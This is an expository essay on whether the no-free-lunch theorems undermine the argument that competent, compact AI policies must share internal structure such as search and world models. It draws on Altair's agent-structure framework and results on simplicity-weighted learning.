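# No-free-lunch objections to the claim that competent general policies must share internal structure

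## The compression argument and the no-free-lunch objection

The compression argument in the theory of AI agents concerns systems that are competent at many different tasks and take little space to write down. It holds that such a system must reuse common machinery across tasks, because separate solutions for all of them would take too much space. Proponents usually take this machinery to be an internal procedure that searches for good plans. One objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results about learning and optimisation. They show that all learning or search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, weighted equally. So no system is competent at everything, and a claim about "generally competent" systems is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

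A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system has observed so far to its next action or answer. For a car's navigation device, the observations are the car's position and the destination, and the action is the next instruction to turn. Each trip is a task. The *task distribution* is the set of trips for which drivers rely on the device, with a weight on each, so a trip to the airport may count for more than a trip to a disused quarry. The *description length* of the policy is the number of bits needed to write it down in some fixed language.

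Suppose the town has 1,000 addresses. The manufacturer could load the device with a *lookup table*, which stores one answer for every possible input. This table would list the next turn for each of 999,000 pairs of position and destination. A *patchwork policy* would take less space. It might combine a few dozen memorised routes and rules of thumb (for anything north of the river, cross at the old bridge) with a means of choosing among them. Or the device could hold a street map and a procedure that works out a route on the spot. That procedure is *internal search*, a process inside a policy that generates or narrows down candidate plans and selects by a criterion while the policy runs. The map is a *world model*, which is information from which the policy can predict the effects of actions. The device uses both the map and the procedure on every trip, so they are *shared structure*, and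 together they take far less space than 999,000 entries.

All three devices could give identical directions. *Behavior versus structure*, a wiki page from the agent-foundations group Dovetail, gives the example of quicksort and bubble sort, which return the same sorted list by different steps. The difference matters when circumstances change. If the old bridge closes, the device with a map needs one correction, while the device with a table needs thousands.

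### From Garrabrant's question to Altair's filter

In August 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked on the forum LessWrong whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. According to *Agent-Structure Problem*, the forum's index page for the topic, this architecture usually involves some search procedure. A giant lookup table is an apparent counterexample, since it could reproduce any agent's behaviour without such an architecture. But some process had to fill in the entries, and if only an agent could have filled them in correctly, then producing the table still required an agent-like architecture.

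John Wentworth (2022) stated the question more precisely in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. He aims to show that a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small portion of their possible states very probably has an internal world model and an internal search process. Wentworth defines search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan. The rest of the system interacts with this process only through that input and output, and this isolation makes search a structural property. The process need not list every possible action and compare the results. Proving only that the system behaves as if it searched would not be enough.

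Even this definition has awkward cases. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint described a planner that repeatedly samples several world models, scores each against the evidence, and uses each to adjust a single plan slightly, in proportion to its score. It should eventually reach the same plan as a conventional agent, but its memory never holds a world model that represents its overall beliefs. Flint granted that it would generally need more computation. The exchange leaves open whether efficiency requires modelling and planning to be separate.

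The fullest statement of the problem comes from Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. The idea is to take all policies, keep those that perform well across a class of environments and fall under a length limit, and ask whether what remains has the structure of an agent. As a series of premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Run every policy in a large class in every environment in another class, and score each policy on its performance across all of them up to time *t*.
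2. Discard any policy whose *regret*, the shortfall between its performance and the best achievable, exceeds some small amount *ε*.
3. Performance alone cannot remove lookup tables, because any well-performing policy could have a table version with the same behaviour.
4. A table needs a row for every possible sequence of observations, so a limit *L* on description length removes it once *t* is large.
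5. A policy that passes both tests must achieve in a short space what the table achieved in a long one, and the structure of that compression is the structure of the policy.
6. If the environments are diverse enough, the compression that works is an agent: a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values that selects among the outcomes.

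The surviving policies form the set {π : regret(π, *t*) ≤ *ε* and length(π) ≤ *L*}. Altair hopes for a function that takes *t*, *ε* and *L* and returns the minimum amount of agent structure that any policy in this set must have. Ideally, this minimum would approach the maximum as the run gets longer and the tests get stricter. Altair keeps the length limit *L* at or above the length of a real agent, because no competent policy would survive a lower limit.

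The first five premises are mostly routine, and the argument depends mainly on the sixth. Altair does not present the sixth as a theorem, or even as a conjecture, because several of its terms are still undefined. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* therefore calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair would find a disproof as exciting as a proof, for practical reasons. If the conjecture is true, an observer could bound how agentic a system is from its behaviour alone. If it is false, some systems could perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being agents, and Dovetail regards such systems as less dangerous.

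Premise 4 is the best supported. With only two possible observations at each step, a table that covers 100 steps needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from a fellowship that Altair ran, gives an exact bound for a table of any size. If the table holds *N* inputs and *N* outputs, all different, its entries take at least 2*N* log₂(2*N*) bits under the best possible encoding. A program of one million bits that answers correctly on about 31,400 such inputs is therefore too short to be a table. The bound is weaker when many inputs share an output, and a table can be the shorter option when there are few inputs.

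However, the bound excludes only pure tables. Readers of the post described a program that first reduces its input by a simple calculation and then looks up the result. For instance, a program can square the last digit of a whole number by discarding the other digits and consulting a table with ten rows. This program is short and correct on infinitely many inputs, even though part of it is a table. Patchworks like this can pass a length test that pure tables fail, so premise 4 does not rule out the more realistic alternative to search.

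Altair requires diverse environments for a different reason, which is that a simple trick can succeed when the tasks are too uniform. Suppose that every environment is a maze without loops and that performance means reaching the exit. A policy that follows the left-hand wall will always succeed, because the wall leads it along every corridor in turn. This rule is short enough to pass the length test as well as the performance test, but it contains no map, no plan and nothing one would want to call a goal.

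Altair imposes the length limit by hand. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, expects training to impose it, restating an argument from a 2019 account of learned search. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more parameters can vary without harming it. Compact policies therefore occupy more of the space of possible networks, and training is more likely to find one. Compactness then favours a few general pieces over many specialised ones, provided that "the environment varies enough". Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that the usual training methods favour networks with small weights, which is not obviously the same as favouring short descriptions. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two might be nearly equivalent. If they are not, the argument could hold for Altair's filter but fail for trained networks.

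### Two strengths of the objection

Some people think the no-free-lunch theorems refute the compression argument. In the settings the theorems cover, every policy has the same average score if all possible environments count equally. Either all policies then satisfy Premise 2 or none do. That leaves length as the only basis for selection, and no policy is shorter than one that always gives the same answer. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, reports a similar but broader claim that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible and that worries about it are therefore overblown.

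This strong version of the objection fails. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* gives the standard reply that the real universe is a special case, far more orderly than one with its atoms placed at random. The objection also proves too much, since the same reasoning would rule out the human brain. Wentworth anticipated the objection when setting out the agent-like structure problem. One can "disprove" the claim by allowing arbitrary environments, much as one can "prove" that learning is impossible, but a useful disproof must still hold when environments are restricted to realistic ones, where influences travel at a finite speed and physical laws are the same everywhere.

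The reply supports the compression argument less than it may seem to, because it shows that broad competence is possible in an orderly world but not that broadly competent policies share internal machinery. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* gives an example of a superintelligence that the theorem permits but whose general competence comes from a patchwork of specialists. It is an entire human research system, with a few copies of the computer scientist Donald Knuth for algorithms and an "army" of John von Neumanns for everything else.

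The weak version of the objection still stands. It concerns what the compression argument assumes about the tasks, not whether competence is possible. It rests on the *No Free Lunch Razor*, the principle that an explanation of why a learner succeeds is wrong or incomplete unless it mentions the regularities in the problems the learner faces. A common explanation of deep learning, that neural networks succeed because they can approximate any function, fails this test. That ability doesn't help them choose the right function from limited data, and other methods that have it do worse. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) defend a related position in the philosophy of induction. They argue that many standard learning algorithms take a model as input alongside the data, and that the model contains the assumptions relative to which the algorithm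 is justified.

Applying the razor to the six premises reveals a gap at the fifth. The premises don't guarantee that the good behaviour can be compressed, or that a single mechanism would compress it. For example, if 100 tasks each have a separate 1,000-bit solution, a patchwork of those solutions takes 100,000 bits, plus a little for choosing among them. Suppose a common core of 20,000 bits is added. If the core reduces what each task still needs to 100 bits, the total falls to 30,000. If it saves only 100 bits per task, the total rises to 110,000 and the patchwork is shorter. The size of the saving depends on what the tasks have in common. The limit *L* forces sharing only if it is below the length of the patchwork.

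The unstated premise is that the tasks share regularities which a short mechanism can exploit, and that this saves enough length for the length limit to exclude a patchwork of separate methods. In *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible*, the pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2022) comes close to stating this premise, arguing that no algorithm would be generally useful without correlations between subtasks. Logan Zoellner replied that simplicity, not common subtasks, explains general usefulness, and argued that a learner that favours simple hypotheses would do well at both the board game Go and factoring large integers, though the two share no subgoals. In response, tailcalled said that a program could do better by working out which of the two tasks it faced and running a separate method for it. Such a two-part patchwork looks like the sensible design for those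 tasks, and nobody would infer from its competence that the parts had much in common.

Altair's framework could include the missing premise but does not yet do so. The candidate environment classes in Altair's post include all mathematically valid functions between the given sets, and Altair allows a uniform weighting for a finite class. Together, these two choices would recreate the no-free-lunch setting. Altair is inclined to weight environments by something like description length, which is already a substantive assumption about which tasks occur. The maze example shows the opposite problem, in which the class is so uniform that a single trick is enough. The class has to be varied enough to prevent this but regular enough for shared machinery to be useful, and it is not obvious in advance how wide a range of classes meets both conditions.

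### Shared structure is not yet search

Competent, compact policies can share structure across tasks without sharing search, though discussions of the compression argument often treat the two as one conclusion. The wall-following rule, for example, is the same in every maze and involves no search. A navigation device for a town laid out as a numbered grid could also work without search. It could tell every driver to go east or west until they reach the right avenue, then north or south until they reach the right street, without using a map or comparing routes.

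Formal results so far support the modest conclusion. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* describes its bound as a "very weak" selection theorem, meaning a result that infers something about a system's structure from the behaviour for which it was selected. The bound shows only that the program is not a table. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, from a Dovetail fellowship, infers more. It models policies as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and places them in a sequence of ever larger environments. A finite table with a default action eventually runs out of entries, after which its score can grow no faster than that of the default action alone. A policy whose score outgrows that of every constant action therefore cannot be a table. It must take at least two actions in response to infinitely many inputs each, and because it has finitely many states,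 it must contain a separate loop for each of those actions.

The proof derives those loops from robust performance plus one assumption about the kind of machine. The loops are real structure, but very little of it. A two-state machine that gives one response to inputs ending in 0 and another to inputs ending in 1 has two such loops. The post describes the result as a long way from agency and suggests stronger assumptions about the environment as one way to get closer to world models or search. This research plan reflects the weak objection that one has to specify more about the tasks to learn more about the policy.

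How much structure tasks share depends on the setting. At one extreme, all mathematically possible tasks are weighted equally and have nothing in common for a policy to exploit. At the other, the tasks that people face in the world share physics, geography and many recurring subproblems. Intermediate settings include tasks weighted by their simplicity, single environments with many goals, and the games and texts used to train neural networks. Each setting needs a separate estimate of how much the tasks share and whether a patchwork of separate solutions would have done as well.

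## All possible tasks weighted equally

The original no-free-lunch theorems cover the extreme case in which all mathematically possible tasks carry equal weight. One theorem is about learning, where a system is given some answers and predicts the rest. Another is about search, where a system tries options one at a time to find a good one. The system tries these options by querying the outside world, unlike in the internal search that the compression argument predicts.

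### Learning from examples

*The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) proves the learning theorem in a general form, but a simple version contains the main idea. It covers all the functions that assign yes or no to each input in a finite set. A learner sees the correct answers for some inputs and predicts the others. Its error is the share of unseen inputs it gets wrong. Averaged over all the functions, this error is exactly one half for every learner.

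The proof starts with the inputs and answers that the learner has seen, and one unseen input *x*. It pairs each function that fits those answers with the function that differs from it only at *x*. Both functions in a pair give the learner the same data, so it makes the same prediction for both. That prediction is right for one and wrong for the other, so the average error at *x* is one half. The same reasoning applies to every other unseen input and to any answers the learner might have seen.

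Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, based on the days before. Over three days, there are 8 possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. Predicting that past patterns will continue therefore has the same record across all 8 histories as predicting that they will reverse.

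The theorem covers only unseen inputs, since otherwise a learner would get credit for repeating what it had memorised. The result also depends on the error measure, and some learners can do better than others under some measures other than a plain count of mistakes.

For a policy that faces many tasks, the more important question is whether experience with some tasks helps with others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it does not when all possible tasks are weighted equally. They apply the same counting argument to complete tasks, treating each as a single data point. However many tasks the learner has seen in full, every possible next task fits that experience equally well.

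In their toy model of evolution, each creature in a very large population carries a fixed function with 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs. Each day brings a new input, and a creature survives if its output equals that input. If the population starts with all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days have a 1 in 19 chance of surviving the fourth, the same as without any selection. Altair's filter also selects policies by performance, so in a population like this one, passing it on some tasks would be no evidence of competence on the rest.

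### Searching for a good option

In the search setting, each point in a finite set has a value, and an algorithm picks points to try. It can use the values it has already seen, but it cannot look inside the function that produces them, and it never tries a point twice. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two such algorithms perform equally well on average over all functions. More precisely, for any algorithms *a* and *b* and any sequence *d* of *m* values,

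Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over all functions *f*. Any measure of performance that depends only on the values found must therefore have the same average for both. Computing time does not count.

For example, suppose there are three points, each with value 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a point with value 1. Search A always tries points 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Search B starts at point 3. If point 3 has value 0, B tries point 1 and then point 2. Otherwise, it tries point 2 and then point 1.

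| Values at points 1, 2, 3 | Sequence A sees | A's tries to find a 1 | Sequence B sees | B's tries to find a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | never | 000 | never |
| 001 | 001 | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| 010 | 010 | 2 | 001 | 3 |
| 011 | 011 | 2 | 110 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 010 | 2 |
| 101 | 101 | 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 110 | 110 | 1 | 011 | 2 |
| 111 | 111 | 1 | 111 | 1 |

Each search produces every possible sequence exactly once, so adapting gives B no advantage. Both searches find a 1 on the first try for four functions, on the second for two, on the third for one, and never for the remaining function.

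The general proof uses the same fact. Anyone who knows a search's rule and the full sequence of values it found can replay the search and recover the function, so different functions must produce different sequences. Since there are as many sequences as functions, each possible sequence occurs exactly once. Searches that stop early also tie, because each shorter sequence is the beginning of the same number of full ones.

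A and B can have equal averages and still differ on individual functions. In the table, A is faster on three functions, by one try each, while B is faster on two, but by two tries on 001. Wolpert and Macready call such asymmetries "head-to-head" distinctions.

Equal performance can still be good performance. Thomas English points out in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* that good values are common and evenly spread in a typical random function. With 2³² points, only about 45 in a million possible search orders fail to find a value in the best 0.001% within a million tries. So a program that tries the points in numerical order is competent and very short, yet has no world model or plan. Prediction is different, because a short program can guess the values of a typical function no better than chance.

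### When all searches tie

The search theorem does not need every function to have equal weight. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) shows that the theorem holds exactly when the distribution over functions stays the same under every permutation of the search points. Two functions must therefore have equal weight if rearranging one function's values among the points produces the other. For three points and two possible values, this groups the functions into four blocks: {000}, {001, 010, 100}, {011, 101, 110} and {111}. Weights can differ between blocks but not within a block.

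The table shows why equal weights within a block are enough. On the block {001, 010, 100}, A and B both see each of the same three sequences once and take two tries on average. If two functions in a block had different weights, one search could see a particular sequence of values only on the heavier function, and another could see it only on the lighter one. A performance measure that rewards only that sequence would then favour the first search.

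When all functions in a class have equal weight, the class meets the condition only if it consists of whole blocks. Few classes do. In the small example, only 15 of the 255 possible classes qualify. With two values, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives 31 of 65,535 classes for four points and about one in 10³⁰⁵ for ten points. They conclude that the condition is unlikely to hold in practice.

However, nobody picks classes of problems at random. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, repeats an earlier objection that any particular class, including the ones people care about, is a negligible fraction of all classes. Igel and Toussaint's argument from neighbouring points is more convincing. Suppose that some points are neighbours and others are not, and that no function in a class has its highest value next to its lowest. If these functions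 are not constant, the class fails the condition, because some permutation would put those two values side by side. Many practical problems have such limits on how abruptly values change.

Tasks can still have plenty of structure when the condition holds. Suppose that 000 and 111 each have a weight of one half and all other functions have zero weight. Each is alone in its block, so all searches tie, yet a single try reveals the other two values. Toussaint (2024) uses a stricter condition in lecture slides titled *No Free Lunch*. The values at different points must be independent and have the same distribution, so seeing one value provides no information about the others. For the compression argument, independence matters more than whether searches tie, since a policy could use the pattern in 000 and 111 to save space.

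### Wolpert's reading and common misreadings

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the uniform distribution over problems as a tool for studying other distributions and for comparing algorithms. He does not believe that all problems are equally common in the world. An algorithm's expected performance is the sum, over all problems, of each problem's probability times the algorithm's performance on it, so an algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with the problems that actually occur. Knowing only that these problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to choose an algorithm. As Wolpert and Macready put it earlier, the structure must be known and reflected in the choice of algorithm.

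Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, in which a scientist tests several learning methods on held-out data and picks the one with the lowest error. Anti-cross-validation picks the one with the highest error. Averaged over all functions, the two procedures do equally well on unseen inputs. Almost any scientist would still prefer cross-validation, but Wolpert argues that nobody has formalised the assumption behind this preference.

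Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert's 1996 paper wrongly placed the burden of proof on users of an algorithm, who were expected to show that the true distribution favours it. In their view, Wolpert should have justified the uniform distribution, which amounts to assuming a universe where learning is impossible. Wolpert had also argued that the uniform case is typical, because algorithms again perform equally well when one averages over all possible distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average needs a justification too.

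McDermott lists several ways researchers misread the search theorem. One is to infer that an algorithm that does well on one kind of problem must do badly on another. The theorem applies to a fixed set of points, so an algorithm's success at planning delivery routes doesn't show how well it will fit curves, or even how well it will plan routes with more stops. Some researchers also cite as evidence for the theorem experiments in which different algorithms win on different problems, but a few dozen problems are far too few for it to apply.

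People also mistake the set of all problems of a familiar type for the set of all functions on the same points. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, so each point is a possible tour and its value is the tour's length. Most ways of assigning lengths to tours do not match any set of distances between cities, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that does well on every travelling salesman problem.

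The no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that each area of application needs its own algorithm, which is the misreading closest to the compression argument. McDermott argues that generic algorithms may already be specialised to the problems people care about, and that these problems can span many areas. The theorem gives no reason to expect a set of specialised algorithms to do better on those problems than one general method.

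### How long a competent policy must be

The theorems compare procedures that start without the answers, whereas the compression argument concerns finished policies, which may already have been trained on the tasks used to test them. A lookup table can store any fixed set of answers, so some policy gets all of them right. A policy can therefore be competent even when the tasks are random, and a counting argument shows how much storage this takes.

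Suppose there are *n* yes/no tasks and a fair coin decides each correct answer, so all 2ⁿ answer keys are equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing a yes/no function on *n* inputs uniformly at random. A policy counts as competent on a key if it gets at most a fraction *e* of the answers wrong, where *e* is less than one half.

1. A fixed policy gives one list of *n* answers. It is competent only on keys that differ from this list in at most *en* places.
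2. At most 2^(*nH*(*e*)) keys are this close, where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). This is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. To see why, imagine using such a coin to decide which answers in the list to change. Each key within *en* changes would come up with probability at least 2^(−*nH*(*e*)), and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.
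3. There are fewer than 2^(*L*+1) policies of *L* bits or less. Together, they are competent on fewer than 2^(*L*+1+*nH*(*e*)) keys.
4. This is a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ keys unless *L* is close to *n*(1 − *H*(*e*)) or larger.

A competent policy therefore typically needs about *n*(1 − *H*(*e*)) bits. With 1,000 tasks and an error rate of 0.1, *H*(*e*) is about 0.469 and the bound is about 531 bits. Fewer than one in a million answer keys have a competent policy of 510 bits or fewer. With no errors allowed, the bound rises to 1,000 bits.

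The bound applies regardless of a policy's internal structure, because the count covers every program of the given length, including those with a planner, a world model or any other shared machinery. In a related result for functions in general, English shows that a program cannot supply more information about a function than its length allows.

Allowing errors makes a small amount of sharing useful. A simple patchwork could store 800 answers and answer yes on the other 200 tasks, which would give about 100 errors for 800 bits. Storing answers jointly can achieve the same error rate with fewer bits. For example, a policy that divides the tasks into groups of three and stores only the majority answer for each group uses a third of a bit per task and gets a quarter of the answers wrong on average. Storing half of the answers and guessing the rest gives the same error rate but takes half a bit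 per task. More elaborate codes can come close to the bound. The rule for reading the stored bits applies to every task, so it counts as shared structure in a narrow sense, but it would work as well for any other answer key and contains no information about these tasks.

*The Cost of Compression* (2026) uses the same kind of random task to study factual errors in systems with limited memory. It treats random facts as a baseline with no logical or semantic shortcuts, not as a description of real knowledge. Its memory limit applies only to the stored answers, not to the questions. The counting bound also leaves out the questions, so a policy that had to recognise which questions it had answers for would need more memory.

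Experiments give a rough idea of how many parameters a neural network needs to store random data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained GPT-style language models on random strings of bits, which rules out generalisation. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter at half precision. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained very small transformers, a common type of neural network, on random labels in 96 runs and found a capacity of about 0.8 bits per parameter. Storing 1,000 random yes/no answers would take roughly 275 parameters at the first rate and 1,270 at the second. A model that also has to learn structured material has less room for random facts, and *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for them is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count.

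The compression argument fails for these tasks whatever the length limit *L*. A limit well below 531 bits almost always excludes every policy with an error rate of 0.1 or less. A limit slightly above 1,000 bits allows a complete lookup table, including the short program that reads it. Between these limits, a policy can pass by storing some of the answers or by storing all of them imprecisely. Premise 5 assumes that a short policy somehow compresses the table, but independent random answers contain no pattern to compress. Competence on these tasks is therefore not evidence of a world model, a planner or any other mechanism that captures something the tasks have in common.

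## Tasks weighted by simplicity

When all possible tasks count equally, almost every task is a patternless list of answers. A common alternative gives simple tasks more weight than complex ones, and Altair leans towards weighting environments this way. Learners can then beat chance, so they can be competent at many tasks without storing every answer. But the compression argument also requires the tasks to have something in common, and a set of simple tasks need not meet that requirement.

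### The universal distribution

The standard weighting of this kind is the *universal distribution*, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Take a task to be a function *f* from a finite set of inputs to answers. Its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs all the answers when given the list of inputs. The task's weight is

*m*(*f*) = *c* · 2^(−*K*(*f*)),

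where the constant *c* makes the weights add up to 1. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the weight.

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) justifies this weighting by supposing that an unknown computer program generated the task. If we choose each bit of the program by coin flip, a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. The probability that a random program outputs *f* equals the weight above, up to a constant factor.

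*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives an example using a small language for sequences built from three symbols. The program that outputs 1 forever takes 3.58 bits and has a weight of about 0.1. (Lengths can be fractional because a choice among three symbols takes log₂ 3 bits.) A program that repeats 01 takes 6.17 bits and has one-sixth of that weight. A program that computes each symbol from the previous two takes 20.43 bits and has a weight below one in a million.

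### Learning and searching among simple tasks

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that this weighting offers a free lunch in classification, meaning that some learner has an expected error below one half on unseen inputs. The learner in their proof sees the yes/no answers for all but a few inputs. If they are all yes, it predicts yes for the rest. Otherwise, it gives whichever constant answer does better on average over the remaining functions. The function that always answers yes keeps a fixed share of the total weight however many inputs there are, while the weight of the functions that differ from it only on the unseen inputs becomes negligible. The learner therefore gains a little on the always-yes function and loses nothing elsewhere. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

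Their second, stronger result concerns a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with the answers it has seen. If it sees the answers for a small fraction *θ* of *n* inputs, its error on the rest is at most roughly 2*K*(*f*)/(*nθ*), provided that the inputs are easy to describe. For a 500-bit rule with a million inputs, 100,000 of them labelled, this bound is about 1%. The full bound also contains constants of perhaps 100 to 500 bits each, which could raise it to about 2%. No program can implement this learner exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

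The bound also requires well-spread training data. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen strings from 0000 to 1111 and the correct answer is the first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that the answer is always 0 and be wrong on the other eight. Such a one-sided sample is unlikely if coin flips decide which inputs the learner sees.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), a neural network and a learner restricted to simple hypotheses both beat chance on the simpler functions of seven yes/no inputs. This result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, which is about performance averaged over all functions.

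When the task is to search for the highest value, simplicity helps much less. Everitt and colleagues first show that a free lunch exists, using functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. A function with its 1 at the first point is simpler than one with its 1 at a point that is hard to describe, so it has more weight. The two functions are rearrangements of each other but have different weights, so Igel and Toussaint's condition for all searches to tie fails once the space is large enough.

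They then prove two limits on its size. For any computable search method, a short program can simulate the method on every possible function and output one on which it finds the maximum last. The program's length depends on the method but not on the number of points, so that function keeps a fixed minimum weight as the space grows. The expected number of tries therefore grows in proportion to the number of points, but the constant of proportionality can be tiny, around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a method that takes 100 bits to describe.

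The other limit, which applies even to search methods that no computer could run, is that a simple function can still be hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function is 0 at every point but one. With a million points, about 20 bits specify where the needle is, whereas a typical yes/no function on those points takes about a million bits. The needle functions are simple enough that together they hold a fixed share of the total weight. Yet if all needle positions are equally likely, any search needs about half a million tries on average, because each 0 rules out only one position.

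### Real data and neural networks

The theorems so far assume that simple tasks carry most of the weight. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, offer evidence that real datasets are in fact simple and that neural networks favour simple functions. Their method turns a trained classifier into a compressed description of a dataset's labels. One first writes down the classifier *p*, then the corrections needed to recover the labels *Y* from its predictions on the inputs *X*. For *n* examples, this gives

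*K*(*Y*|*X*)/*n* ≤ CE/ln 2 + (*K*(*p*) + 2 log₂ *K*(*p*) + *c*)/*n*,

where CE is the classifier's average cross-entropy loss, a measure of how much the correct labels surprise it. Suppose there are 100,000 yes/no labels, the corrections take 0.3 bits each, and the classifier compresses to 20,000 bits. The description takes about 50,000 bits in total, half the length of the plain list.

Goldblum and colleagues use the inequality in reverse to derive their own no-free-lunch theorem. Random labels can almost never be compressed, so no classifier can do appreciably better than guessing on them unless its length grows with the dataset. The counting bound for random tasks also implies this.

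Goldblum and colleagues found that small neural networks could compress real labels to well below the length of a plain list for most of the tabular datasets they tried. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, did the same for the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets. These results rule out random labels with extremely high confidence.

In another experiment, they turned rows of tables into images, with one pixel per column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. The data covered subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web pages. Neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other, so the networks' built-in assumptions about images were of no use, but the networks still predicted well. The researchers explain most of this performance with a bound on how far a classifier's error on new data can exceed its training error. With probability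 at least 1 − *δ*, the gap is at most

√((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))/(2*n*)),

where *K* is the length of the compressed classifier. A classifier of 10,000 bits trained on 100,000 examples has a gap of at most 19 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a large network that compresses well can have a tight bound.

To test for the same preference in language models, they generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 models gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest expression for it, and the larger models favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even GPT-2 models with random, untrained weights favoured repetitive sequences of two symbols, though less than trained ones did. The preference therefore cannot come entirely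 from the training text.

### One learner or one policy

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can serve many domains. They also calculate that choosing among 100 million models with 20,000 validation examples is safe, because the chosen model's error on new data will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its validation error. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also recommends combining flexibility with a preference for simplicity to build general-purpose learners.

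However, the compression argument is about policies, and a learner is a procedure for producing them. The network trained on airline delays and the one trained on web clicks came from the same procedure but had separate weights, and nothing in the experiment required them to share any learned internal structure.

One of the experiments builds its general learner from two separate image classifiers. GoogLeNet is small and does well on small datasets, while ViT is larger and does better on big ones. The researchers trained both and averaged their outputs, with a penalty that favoured GoogLeNet unless ViT fitted the data better. The combination did well on both small and big datasets, but it is a single learner only in the sense that no human has to choose between the two classifiers.

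Later researchers also dispute how strongly neural networks are biased towards simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examined networks with random weights and found that this bias depends on components such as ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs), residual connections and layer normalisation, and is not inherent to neural networks. However, Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that functions that much narrower networks can also compute occupy disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. This is close to Wentworth's reason for expecting training to find compact policies. But a narrow network is not quite a short program, and it is still unknown whether the result extends to short programs in general.

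The disagreement is sharper for language models. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that their predictions approximate those of the universal distribution. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* disputes this and proposes testing whether a model's predictions reflect program lengths or only symbol statistics.

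*The Density of Thought* (2026) reports a preference for complexity. In ten models released between 2019 and 2023, syntactically complex sentences were more likely than simple ones, by a factor that grew from 1.40 to 1.50. In a synthetic test, small models were also more than twice as accurate at learning distributions that favoured complexity as at learning ones that favoured simplicity. These findings do not contradict the GPT-3 result, because syntactic complexity is different from program length, but they do show that a claim about simplicity means little unless it specifies the measure.

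Classical learning theory proves that a learner restricted to a simple class of models will have similar errors on old and new data. Newer accounts instead explain success on new data by the simplicity of the individual model that training finds. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) objects to all such explanations, arguing that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to success on new data and that the word "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption.

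The bound in the tabular experiment partly supports the objectors. A version of it holds for any weighting of classifiers fixed before seeing the data, including one that favours long and convoluted programs. Short programs have an advantage only because they happen to fit real labels well. Goldblum and colleagues have good evidence of this fit in their datasets, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

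### Simple in which language?

A task's description length depends on the language, and a language can be designed to make almost any chosen task simple. The usual reply is the invariance theorem. Changing the language changes every task's complexity by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter. But if a task's weight halves with each extra bit of description length, a constant of 100 bits can change the relative weight of two tasks by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

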